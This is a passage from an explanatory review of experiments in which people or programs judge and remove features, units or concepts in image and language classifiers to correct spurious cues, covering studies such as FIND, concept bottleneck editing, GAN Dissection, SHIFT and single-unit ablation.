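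The third experiment comes closest to the purpose of such edits because it included test texts from a different source than the training texts. The researchers trained a classifier to separate Christian from atheist posts in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, and also tested it on web pages about the same two subjects. Many features for atheism had learned the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. The researchers disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 features, following the workers' votes. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. This would be expected if the names were a spurious cue that helped only where the same people were posting.

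A second classifier, which learned to classify reviews of clothes as positive or negative, had no such obvious fault, and the workers rejected only six features. One of them responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews but didn't explain why the reviewer liked the clothes. After the six were removed, macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothes, but rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music and from 0.793 to 0.797 on a mixture of products. Both gains were statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

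The extra fine-tuning could explain part of these gains. FIND compares the original classifier with one that has lost some features and then been trained further, so the difference includes the effects of both steps. The extra training is unlikely to explain the whole improvement on the web pages, because it used the same newsgroup posts, names included, and adjusted only the final layer. However, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not test fine-tuning alone.

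Their other experiments provide a partial control. Disabling the ten best Yelp features gave a score of 0.676, while disabling the ten worst by the same procedure gave 0.743. In the occupation classifier, the crowd and the annotator disabled almost the same number of features, with clearly different effects on bias. The choice of features must have mattered in these cases. The newsgroup experiment has no equivalent comparison. Its classifier had only 863 training texts, so removing any 14 features might have reduced overfitting, as Le Cun and colleagues argued that removing unnecessary weights does. Disabling 14 randomly chosen features for comparison would have shown whether the participants' choices mattered.

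### Thirty people edit an image classifier

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, included a random control and did not retrain after the edits. They started with an existing image network, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Next they represented each of many named concepts, such as "dog" or "pillow", as a direction c in the space of embeddings. The score of a concept for an image x with embedding f(x) is

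f(x)·c / ‖c‖²

which measures how far the embedding extends in the concept's direction. A simple linear classifier then multiplies the concept scores by weights and adds them up for each class. The scores form the "bottleneck" of the title, because the classifier sees nothing else about the image.

Each editing task involved five classes, one of which had a spurious cue. In one task, every training picture of a bed also contained a dog, but the test pictures of beds did not. The fix is to set the weight of "dog" for the class "bed" to zero. This removes no neurons, and any other classes that use "dog" still use it. The edit is much narrower than FIND's, which removed a feature from every class at once.

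The researchers first made the edit themselves, in ten tasks where they knew the cue. Setting its weight to zero raised average accuracy on the affected class only from 0.656 to 0.686. Accuracy improved in five tasks, stayed the same in two and fell in three. Removing a large positive weight lowers the class's total score, so the classifier chooses other classes too often. The researchers therefore scaled up the remaining positive weights to restore the original sum of the positive weights. If the positive weights were 3, 1 and 1 and the first was pruned, the other two would each become 2.5. With this correction, average accuracy reached 0.750, and accuracy fell in none of the tasks. Further training on pictures from the test setting gave an average accuracy of 0.859.

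Rescaling may increase errors on other classes, which this experiment could not detect because the researchers reported accuracy only on the affected class. A classifier that predicts "bed" more often will recognise more beds, but it may also label more sofas as beds.

For the user study, 30 volunteers who worked or did research in machine learning each edited nine classifiers. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune. The instructions named the class and suggested removing unrelated concepts, but did not reveal the spurious cue. The volunteers saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine. They pruned an average of 3.65 concepts per classifier in about 34 seconds.

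| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class | Accuracy on all five classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.803 |
| Random pruning of as many concepts | 0.604 | not averaged here |
| Pruning by volunteers | 0.719 | 0.822 |
| Greedy pruning with test answers | 0.740 | 0.823 |
| Fine-tuning on the test setting | 0.824 | 0.799 |

Random pruning made the classifiers slightly worse, so the gain came from the volunteers' judgement. The volunteers achieved about four fifths of the improvement of the greedy method, which repeatedly removed whichever of the ten concepts most improved accuracy on the test pictures. Greedy pruning can miss the best set of concepts to remove, because the best concept to remove first may not belong to that set. The volunteers' average was higher than the greedy result in three of the nine tasks.

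The study's main results cover only the affected class, not the other four. The last column of the table therefore shows average overall accuracy, calculated from the figures that Yuksekgonul and colleagues give for each task in an appendix. With equal numbers of test pictures per class, a gain of 0.099 on one class alone would raise overall accuracy by 0.020. The actual rise was 0.019, so the volunteers' edits barely reduced accuracy on the other classes. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the affected class by twice as much but lowered it on the other four by an average of about 0.056, which left the classifier slightly less accurate overall than before.

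Results varied by volunteer and by task. All 30 volunteers improved the classifiers on average across the nine tasks, but only eight improved every classifier, and four improved fewer than six. For keyboards that had always appeared with cats, average accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.787, with a standard deviation of about 0.115 across volunteers. For televisions beside fireplaces, it rose only from 0.420 to 0.459, and the volunteers' results were close together.

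Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a version with a second predictor, which uses the whole embedding to recover accuracy that the named concepts miss. In principle, the cue can still affect the answer through this predictor. The volunteers nevertheless raised accuracy on the affected class from 0.642 to 0.736, nearly the same gain as without the second predictor. In the researchers' own experiment with known cues, the gain after rescaling was 0.058 with the second predictor and 0.093 without it.

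### Removal with and without retraining

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) measured removal separately from the training that follows, which FIND did not do. Six computer science graduate students flagged spurious concepts in two kinds of classifier. The first, PIP-Net, compares parts of an image with patches it has learned from the training images, and the students saw the ten patches that activated each concept most. The second was a post-hoc concept bottleneck like the one above, with concepts described in words. The researchers used Waterbirds and MetaShift, a collection in which cats and dogs tend to appear in different surroundings. The table gives percentage accuracy on the group of images the classifier handled worst, such as waterbirds on land.

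| Edit | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Bottleneck, Waterbirds | Bottleneck, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Removal and CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removal helped PIP-Net a little, and ordinary retraining undid part of the gain. In the bottleneck, removal seriously harmed performance, but retraining restored it to at least its original level. Fine-tuning can therefore hide the benefit of a good edit or produce an improvement that the edit did not. This makes the control missing from FIND more important, although FIND used different networks and the comparison can't show which effect occurred there.

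The students' choices harmed the bottleneck, whereas the 30 volunteers succeeded with the same type of model. This may be because the volunteers pruned weights for only one class of five, while the students' choices removed concepts from the whole classifier. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a bottleneck with only 10 to 30 concepts had relied on the shortcut instead of the relevant concepts, and so had little else to base its predictions on once the shortcut was removed. PIP-Net had between 100 and 200 concepts. An imbalance between the class scores, which the earlier study corrected by rescaling, may also have contributed to the harm.

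With ordinary retraining, the bottleneck also learned replacements for what the students removed. It had recognised waterbirds partly by "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake". Without these, it learned to use "water", and for landbirds it replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo". Pruning alone can leave a similar dependence. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), researchers pruned 40 of 512 neurons from a skin-cancer classifier. This improved its accuracy on clean images, but the classifier remained highly sensitive to rulers, plasters and reddened skin.

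CBDebug, the researchers' own method, uses the students' judgements to change the training data. It measures how strongly each flagged concept is present in every training image. It then gives more weight to images that break the usual pairing of concept and class, such as a waterbird on grass, and adds the flagged backgrounds to some of the others. This gave the best worst-group result of the four edits in every column, so the judgements helped more when used to change the training data than when used to delete concepts. However, the bottleneck's score on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16.2.

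### Where people agree, and who needs to be asked

Two students judged each trained copy of a classifier, and Enouen and Galhotra measured how far they agreed. With PIP-Net's image patches, average agreement was 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift. With concepts described in words, it was only 51.4% and 44.8%. The researchers do not define the measure, so the low figures are hard to interpret. If it is the share of concepts on which both students gave the same answer, 51.4% is about what coin tosses would produce. A patch of forest is clearly not part of a bird, but a phrase such as "tree-clinging-like body" is harder to judge. The way researchers display a feature may therefore affect the choice of edit as much as who makes that choice.

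FIND reveals less about such differences because it combined ten answers into a vote or an average. A six-to-four vote to remove a feature had the same result as a unanimous one, which hides cases where a sizeable minority had a reason to object.

The students' task did not require a person either, because a language model can supply common knowledge such as that a beach is not part of a bird. When Enouen and Galhotra gave the bottleneck's text concepts to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, it flagged more concepts than the students did. Removing them without retraining lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8% to 2.5%. However, using its judgements with CBDebug gave 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, close to the students' 51.9% and 89.3% given how much the results varied.

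These designs can show that people recognise a spurious cue presented in readable form, and that following their advice can improve performance on data without the cue. The participants also had help. Enouen and Galhotra explained the problem to the students with the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by snow, and said they had added some possibly spurious concepts to the list.

The designs can't show whether the approach would work on a large language model. FIND needed 300 answers for 30 features, or ten each. At that rate, a layer of 768 units would need 7,680 answers, and the 458,752 neurons of the language model in the earlier calculation would need about 4.6 million. The earlier bound on judgements does not apply here because it concerns ratings of results. Most neurons in a large model would also be harder to summarise than a detector that responds to two-word phrases.

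None of these studies recruited specialists who disagree about which evidence should count, such as doctors with different views of a symptom. In most of the tasks, the test labels determined who was right. The abuse detector task came closest to a dispute over values, and its outcome depended on a rule the researchers chose. If people disagree about whether an answer is respectful, there is no correct label to show which side's edit is better, so a study would have to ask held-out raters from both sides.

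### Editing tools since 2025

Newer studies have made editing faster and brought it to language models, but they measure different things. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, built a tool that lets people remove learned image patches, called prototypes, from a classifier and see a corrected version within seconds. The tool calculates in advance all the sets of final-layer weights that keep the training loss below a chosen limit. It uses a second-order approximation like the one in *Optimal Brain Damage*, but includes the cross terms. When a person rejects a prototype, the tool searches for a set of weights that gives that prototype zero weight. If there is none, it reports that the prototype cannot be removed within the limit. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

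To test accuracy, the researchers removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from classifiers of birds, cars and dogs. Setting the prototypes' weights to zero reduced accuracy, but the new method and a simpler one that recalculated the remaining weights both preserved it. In a separate user study, participants used the tool to correct a bias the researchers had introduced into a bird classifier. The limit on training loss guards against careless removals, but, like automatic pruning, it could also protect a spurious cue.

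Some methods for language models, such as SHIFT, leave the choice of features to researchers. In the user study of *ConceptViz* (2025), 12 computer science students worked with features from sparse autoencoders. They could search for a concept, see which texts activated a feature, and then strengthen or suppress it and compare the model's output. The study evaluated how well the tool helped them understand features and how easy it was to use, not whether their edits improved the model.

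A demonstration of the tool shows why it is useful to look at both the texts and the output. An expert examined a feature automatically described as "references to plants and plant-related topics" and found that it also responded strongly to "plant" in the sense of a factory. Strengthening the feature made a story about a garden mention more plants, and suppressing it made the story focus more on surroundings and feelings.

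Even an accurate description of what activates a feature may be a poor guide to editing it. In tests on Google's Gemma 2 models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features whose activations match their associated words from features that make the model produce those words. Features of only the first kind were much less effective for steering than the second, even when they looked relevant to the concept. A mentor who sees only the texts that activate a feature, as FIND's workers did, could therefore approve an edit that has very little effect.

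*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) avoids this difficulty by letting people judge the edited text itself. For each writing request, the system generates several drafts with a small language model and finds up to three directions in which the activations vary most between drafts. A second model labels these directions, for example as warmth or length, and each becomes a slider. Moving a slider adds a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model writes a new draft. This is activation biasing in which the user chooses the size of the offset by trial and error.

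Sixteen participants used both the sliders and an ordinary interface that accepted only typed instructions. With the sliders, they reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and about the same success. Fifteen disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in words. The sliders thus helped people find preferences as well as express them, but the participants judged their own success. Their edits applied only to their own drafts, and resetting a slider removed the offset.

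## Experiments in which researchers judged features and removed them

Writers who adjust a slider for their own drafts can judge the result themselves, but an edit meant for everyone who uses a model needs measurements. In several experiments, the same researchers chose the fault to correct, judged the features and tested the edit. This let them make careful judgements quickly, but knowing what they were looking for could have biased them.

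### Switching off the units behind visible flaws

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into images, and a second network learns to tell those images from photographs. The generators produced scenes such as living rooms and churches, some with obvious flaws. Each unit in a generator outputs a grid of activations that covers the image, so a person can see where in the image the unit was active.

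The researchers took a sample of 1,000 images and, for each of the 512 units in one layer, looked at the ten images that activated it most. They flagged 20 units whose images had noticeable flaws, which took about ten minutes, and set the activations of those units to zero. For comparison, they did the same with 20 units chosen at random.

| Units set to zero | Distance from real photographs | Edited image preferred |
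|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flagged units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images after a recognition network has processed them; a lower distance is better. The preferences come from 20,000 judgements by crowdworkers on whether an edited image looked more realistic than the original. These raters were held out, meaning they had no part in choosing the units.

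The distance test used generated images that strongly activated the flagged units, so it measures how well the edit repairs flawed images, not how much it improves an average one. Selecting images that strongly activate any given unit also produces an unusual set, and silencing that unit might make the set more normal even if the unit caused no flaws. The crowdworkers' preferences are stronger evidence because the workers compared each edited image with its original.

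Bau and colleagues say that the flawless parts of the pictures stayed the same, but they support this with examples rather than a count. Their experiments on removing objects reveal more about side effects. In a generator of conference rooms, silencing 20 units per type of object removed most people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. In some other scenes, paintings or similar objects appeared where windows had been. The researchers suspect that a generator can hardly leave out objects that define a scene, such as chairs in a conference room. A person can't tell from what activates a unit whether removing it will leave a blank wall or a painting.

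The images that activate a unit most strongly can also give a misleading picture of what it detects. In a separate test, crowdworkers who saw the 20 images that most activated one unit described it as a sofa unit, but across 1,000 images the unit responded mostly to ceilings. Such conflicts were rare. An automatic method confidently labelled 154 of the units that people had described consistently, and the workers rejected only five of those labels.

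Bau and colleagues also tried to find the flawed units automatically. They scored each unit by how unrealistic the images that activated it most were, and ten of the 20 worst-scoring units were among the 20 that people had flagged. Silencing the worst-scoring units also repaired images. However, *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) reports that two automatic rankings missed some of the units behind a texture error. Silencing the top 20 units in either ranking did not remove the error, but silencing 15 units that the researchers had picked by hand did. Silencing more units gradually removed one flaw but badly degraded the rest of the picture, so extending an automatic list is not a safe remedy.

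### SHIFT and the profession classifier

A text classifier that relies on the wrong evidence may still answer every training example correctly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created an extreme case of this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to test a method they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession predicted the answer equally well, so nothing in the training data favoured the intended evidence. The classifier was a single linear layer on top of activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model.

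The next step was to find the features that drove the classifier's answers. The researchers had trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of Pythia. For each feature, they estimated how much setting its activation f to zero would change the classifier's loss:

change in loss ≈ −f × (average slope of the loss between 0 and f)

This is the slope term of the earlier expansion with δ = −f, except that the program averages the slope over ten points as f goes to zero. If the loss is ½(f − 1)² and f starts at 1, the initial slope is 0, which wrongly implies that removing the feature would have no effect. Averaging over the ten points gives an estimated increase in loss of 0.55, close to the true increase of 0.5. The method still considers features one at a time, so it could miss two features if each compensates for the other's removal.

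The researchers examined the 67 features with large enough estimated effects. For each, they read the passages from a general collection of text that activated it most, and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to words about women in biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. A feature they kept responded to "RN" and "nurse".

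They then set the 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the original biased biographies with the 55 features still set to zero. Gender accuracy in the table is the percentage of answers that match the person's gender when "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female, so the ideal is about 50%.

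| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns also let readers calculate how much accuracy the edit lost on biographies that fit the training pattern, those of male professors and female nurses. For these, an answer is right about both profession and gender or wrong about both. For the other two groups, it is right about exactly one. With equal groups, accuracy on the biographies that fit the pattern is therefore the sum of the two figures minus 50. It fell from 99.3% to 92.5% under SHIFT, while accuracy on the others rose from 24.5%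 to 84.5%. A test that contained only male professors and female nurses would have shown only the drop.

Marks and colleagues had planned to judge neurons in the same way, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The neuron row in the table therefore involves no human judgement. Instead, they used the gender labels of the balanced data to find the 55 neurons most responsible for gender accuracy, and replaced their activations with averages. Even though they used these labels, the resulting classifier still relied heavily on gender, as one would expect if many of the neurons were polysemantic. In a related test, machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential units from 0 to 100. Neurons averaged 36.0 and autoencoder features 81.5.

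Using the same labels to choose 55 features gave the same profession accuracy as the researchers' judgement. The reported accuracy on the worst group was higher with the researchers' judgement, at 76.0% against 62.9%, but the 62.9% figure is doubtful. If the four groups are equal in size, the other two numbers in that row imply that no group can be below about 68%.

After retraining on biographies that were as biased as before, the classifier performed as well as one trained on balanced data. When Enouen and Galhotra retrained their classifier, it learned to use substitutes for the removed background concepts. In this experiment, however, gender accuracy fell slightly further after retraining, perhaps because the 55 features held most of the gender information that the linear layer could use.

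The experiment does not separate the judges' contribution from that of the search for influential features. The researchers looked at 67 features, removed 55 (82%) and kept 12. None of the comparisons removed 55 of the 67 at random, which would have kept about two of the same 12 on average. The gap between the result of that comparison and 88.5% would directly measure what the judges added.

### Replacing the human judge

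Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. They scored each edit by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on the intended concept − original accuracy)

On the figures above, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, and the neuron edit 0.44.

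The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human judge. For each feature, it received five passages that activated the feature and the five words that the feature promoted most, and it rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to each concept. The researchers compared its ratings with their own labels for 60 examples. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These values may overstate agreement, because the researchers had revised the prompt after looking at disagreements in the same examples. The model also tended to rate related features as unrelated, which could cause SHIFT to remove useful evidence about profession.

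Despite these errors, scores with and without the model's filter had a correlation of 0.81. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the version without a judge is a good, much faster stand-in for the original when comparing autoencoders. But a correlation only measures whether scores rise and fall together, so it would still be 1 if dropping the filter lowered every score by 0.2. The result therefore supports ranking autoencoders without a judge, but it doesn't show that an edit is equally good without one or compare human edits with automatic ones.

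One of the versions without a judge trains a second classifier to predict gender and removes the features that contribute most to its predictions. Nobody has to read the features, but someone has to identify gender as the problem and supply gender labels. The language model likewise received both concepts in its prompt. In both cases, a person still decided what the classifier should ignore, and the program only applied that decision to individual features.

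Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, replaced the judge with labels. They ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, tried removing between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. Their contribution was the features themselves, which came from autoencoders that they had trained further on text resembling the biographies. They report that this raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. Better features can thus improve an edit even if the judge stays the same. However, SHIFT's main attraction is that it needs no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. This procedure does need them, and a developer who has such examples can train on them directly.

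This evidence, together with Enouen and Galhotra's comparison of students with a language model, suggests that it is a poor use of people's time to have them answer questions such as whether "husband" has to do with gender. Human judgement is harder to replace when people have not yet identified a fault or disagree about whether something is a fault.

### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned to use gender. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead removes directions in a model's activations while the model learns from new examples. People choose these directions by judging which ones represent unwanted concepts. The aim is to change how the model generalises without changing the examples. SHIFT's retraining step does something similar on a smaller scale, because the 55 features remain off while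 the linear layer learns.

The standard way to remove a direction is projection, which subtracts the concept's pattern as in the earlier two-unit example. With z for the activations and v for the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

z′ = z − (z·v)v

The slope of the loss along v is then zero during training, so the model can't reduce its errors by strengthening or weakening the concept in that direction. If the examples fit both an intended and an unwanted explanation, this should favour the intended one.

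The unwanted concept may still reach later layers in another form. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested projection on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted the bird perfectly during training, and found that it can leave information about the background in the way activations vary together. Suppose two activations are both 1 or both −1, equally often, when the background is water, and have opposite signs, equally often each way, when it is land. Each activation averages zero for both backgrounds, and no weighted sum of the two can separate water from land. But their product is 1 for water and −1 for land, so a later layer could still use the background if it can compute something like a product. A developer who checked only with a linear classifier would conclude that the concept was gone.

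Fel and colleagues also derived conditions under which a concept in a simplified two-layer network moves to a new direction or returns. These results show ways projection can fail, but they don't measure how well Casademunt and colleagues' method worked on its own tasks.

Removing a concept can also be the wrong goal. A model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it, so deleting its representation of harm could make it less safe. Fel and colleagues therefore propose leaving the concept in the activations and training the model not to rely on it. They add a penalty to the training loss:

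total loss = task loss + λ × average of ν²

Here ν measures how much the output changes when the concept changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear output w·z, projecting out v changes the output by (z·v)(w·v). Training can shrink this product by reducing w·v, in which case the output stops depending on the concept. It can also reduce z·v, in which case the concept fades or moves away from the direction the developer was watching.

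On the same version of Waterbirds, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to its ceiling with three training methods. Fel and colleagues could still find the concept afterwards by fitting a new linear classifier in most of the settings they examined, including language models. Developers can therefore check for the concept later, but they have to fit a new detector instead of trusting the old one. Someone also has to supply v before training begins, so for Waterbirds they must already suspect the background. In a test on chest X-rays, the researchers partly avoided this by using a sparse autoencoder to identify spurious concepts automatically.

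### Matched random controls

Random removals can be too weak a baseline for judging deliberate ones. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders for the main stream of activations that runs between layers, only about 60 of 32,768 features were typically active on a given word. A random set of 55 features would therefore include an active one only about one time in ten. Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing, so almost any deliberately chosen set would seem to matter more than a random one.

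Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a stricter control with the language model Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model four kinds of task that it had to work out from the prompt. One was to find an earlier occurrence of a random sequence of words and copy the word that had followed it. Another was to learn which pairs of trigger words went with which label. The researchers chose features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and similarly consistent across different versions of the prompt, so no person judged the features.

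They then set each chosen group of features to zero at the last position in the prompt. Because an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, they added back the part it had missed, so the result reflected only the removed features. They tested only examples that the unedited model had answered correctly, so accuracy before the edit was 100%. For each chosen group, they also removed 20 random groups of the same size, with features that were active about as often and as strongly as those in the chosen group. The table shows five of the 12 results, with the standard deviation across the random groups.

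| Task | Autoencoder | Features removed | Chosen features | Matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling by trigger words | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% ± 4.0 |
| Completing an invented rule | TopK | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% ± 1.8 |
| Copying | TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% ± 1.1 |
| Translating a word | TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% ± 0.6 |
| Copying | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% ± 0.4 |

TopK and ReLU autoencoders limit the number of active features in different ways. The difference between the last two columns shows how much of the effect depends on which features were removed. It is 75.2 percentage points for the trigger words but only 2.6 points for copying with the ReLU autoencoder, where the full drop from 100% was 4.3 points. In all 12 cases, removing the chosen features did more damage than removing the matched groups did on average.

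This control rules out the explanation that removing any equally active features would have had the same effect. It can't show that the effect is confined to one task, and some of the features were active across several. Showing that requires a test on tasks the edit should not affect. Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test by removing the features for one class of text and comparing the loss of accuracy on that class with the loss on related classes.

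If the same control were applied to SHIFT, random sets from the same list would resemble the judges' choice, because any two sets of 55 features from a list of 67 share at least 43. A clearer experiment would compare the judges' ten most objectionable features with other groups of ten that have similar activity and a similar estimated effect on the classifier. The random units in *GAN Dissection* were not matched in this way, but that matters less because the edit improved the images, and removing active units at random would more likely have damaged them.

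Hoang and colleagues also examined whether removing a feature has the same effect in different contexts. They measured how removal changed the model's scores for every possible next word, and found that the direction of the change was consistent for few features. Features associated with facts, such as the country a city belongs to, had more regular effects than features associated with copying or following a rule. A judge who has seen the effect of removing a feature in a few passages therefore can't assume that the effect will be the same elsewhere, even if the feature's description is accurate.

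### What the judges already knew

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. Their experiment does not test this, because the people who judged the features had themselves arranged for gender to predict profession. They could ask whether a feature was about gender, while someone without that knowledge would have to ask whether it was relevant to being a professor or a nurse, which can be much harder. A judge would reject a feature for "née" using either question, but the two questions may lead to different answers for a feature that responds to volunteering or to formal prose. A judge who knows that gender is the unintended signal also knows what to do in doubtful cases, such as a feature that combines nursing with female pronouns.

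The problem is less serious in *GAN Dissection*, because Bau and colleagues looked for any visible flaw, and crowdworkers who had not chosen the units confirmed that the images looked better. It remains just as serious in the automated versions of SHIFT, because the prompt or the labels specified gender.

There is some evidence that judges can succeed without being told the spurious cue. The volunteers who edited concept bottlenecks did, but they had only ten named concepts to consider and knew which class was at fault. Reading passages for 67 features of a language model is harder, and the judges would not know whether anything was wrong.

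A fair test would use judges who had not built the classifiers. Some classifiers would contain different planted cues, and others none. Those without planted cues are needed to show how often judges remove useful features when there is nothing to correct. A judge who rejected 55 of 67 features in a sound classifier could badly damage it.

A judge who removed the right features without knowing which cue the model relied on would still have trouble confirming that the edit worked. The balanced biographies separate gender from profession, but researchers had to suspect gender before they could assemble them. When the cue is unknown, a developer can test the edited model on data from another source, as FIND did with web pages, and hope that the cue is absent or works differently there.

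## Removing single units from image classifiers

A mentor who judges units by inspection assumes that what a unit recognisably responds to shows what the network uses it for. If a unit responds to beds, removing it should affect the recognition of beds and little else. Researchers have examined this assumption closely in image classifiers, where they can remove each unit in turn and count the mistakes. Programs chose the units in these experiments, so the results concern whether what a unit responds to predicts the effect of removing it, and don't measure how well people judge units. In the convolutional networks below, a unit is one detector applied across the whole image, and removing it means setting its entire grid of activations to zero.

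### How selective a unit is

Class selectivity measures how strongly a unit favours one class of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, calculated each unit's average activation for every class and then its

selectivity = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max)

μmax is the unit's highest class average, and μ−max is its average over all other classes. If a unit averages 4 on pictures of waterfalls and 1 on everything else, its selectivity is 3/5, or 0.6. Selectivity is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and 1 for a unit that only one class activates.

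A unit with low selectivity can still be informative. Suppose a unit averages 4 on each of five classes and 0 on five others. Its activation separates the two groups perfectly, but its selectivity is only about 0.38. High selectivity can also mislead when there are many classes. Among 1,000 classes, a unit that averages 4 on ten dog breeds and 0 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.98, although it responds to ten classes. A person might also easily recognise that a unit detects grass or curved edges, even if the unit favours no class.

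### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For some copies of each network, they shuffled some of the training labels. A network can learn a shuffled label only by memorising the picture that goes with it.

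The researchers then set more and more units to zero in random order and recorded accuracy on the training images. Accuracy always started near 100% and ended at the level of guessing. It fell sooner in networks trained on shuffled labels, although a larger number of wrong labels did not always mean an earlier fall. Adding random noise to all the units produced the same difference.

The pattern also appeared in networks trained on unshuffled labels. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best tolerated removals better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks trained with various settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general pattern, so a random removal is more likely to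 affect something the network uses.

The damage from an edit therefore depends on the network as well as the unit. Removing units may do the most harm in networks that have memorised their training data, which may also be the networks most in need of correction. However, some of the accuracy lost in the shuffled-label experiments was on memorised wrong labels, which nobody would want to keep. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, and Morcos and colleagues left tests on images from a different distribution to future work.

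In the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing activations with their means did more damage than replacing them with zero. This conflicts with Asiaee's calculation, described earlier, in which the mean is the least harmful constant. That calculation holds only for small changes, so a developer who plans to remove many units at once should try both values.

### Damage to single classes

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more by removing units one at a time from networks trained on correct labels and measuring the increase in test loss. For the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many of the highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.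 In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, though they had not measured selectivity for features such as fur or curves.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on individual classes as well as average accuracy. They trained the networks AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. In the worst case, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

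Average accuracy hardly moved because each scene accounts for only 200 of the 73,000 Places test images. A drop of 50 percentage points on waterfalls adds 100 errors, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.14 points. Small gains on other classes can offset that loss. A developer who compared only the overall figures would approve the removal and miss the additional errors on waterfalls.

For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest drop will look big partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared these results with a random baseline. They rotated the layer's activations onto new axes, each a random mixture of all the units, and removed one axis at a time. The largest class drops were smaller than when they removed units, so the units were more specialised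 than random directions in the layer.

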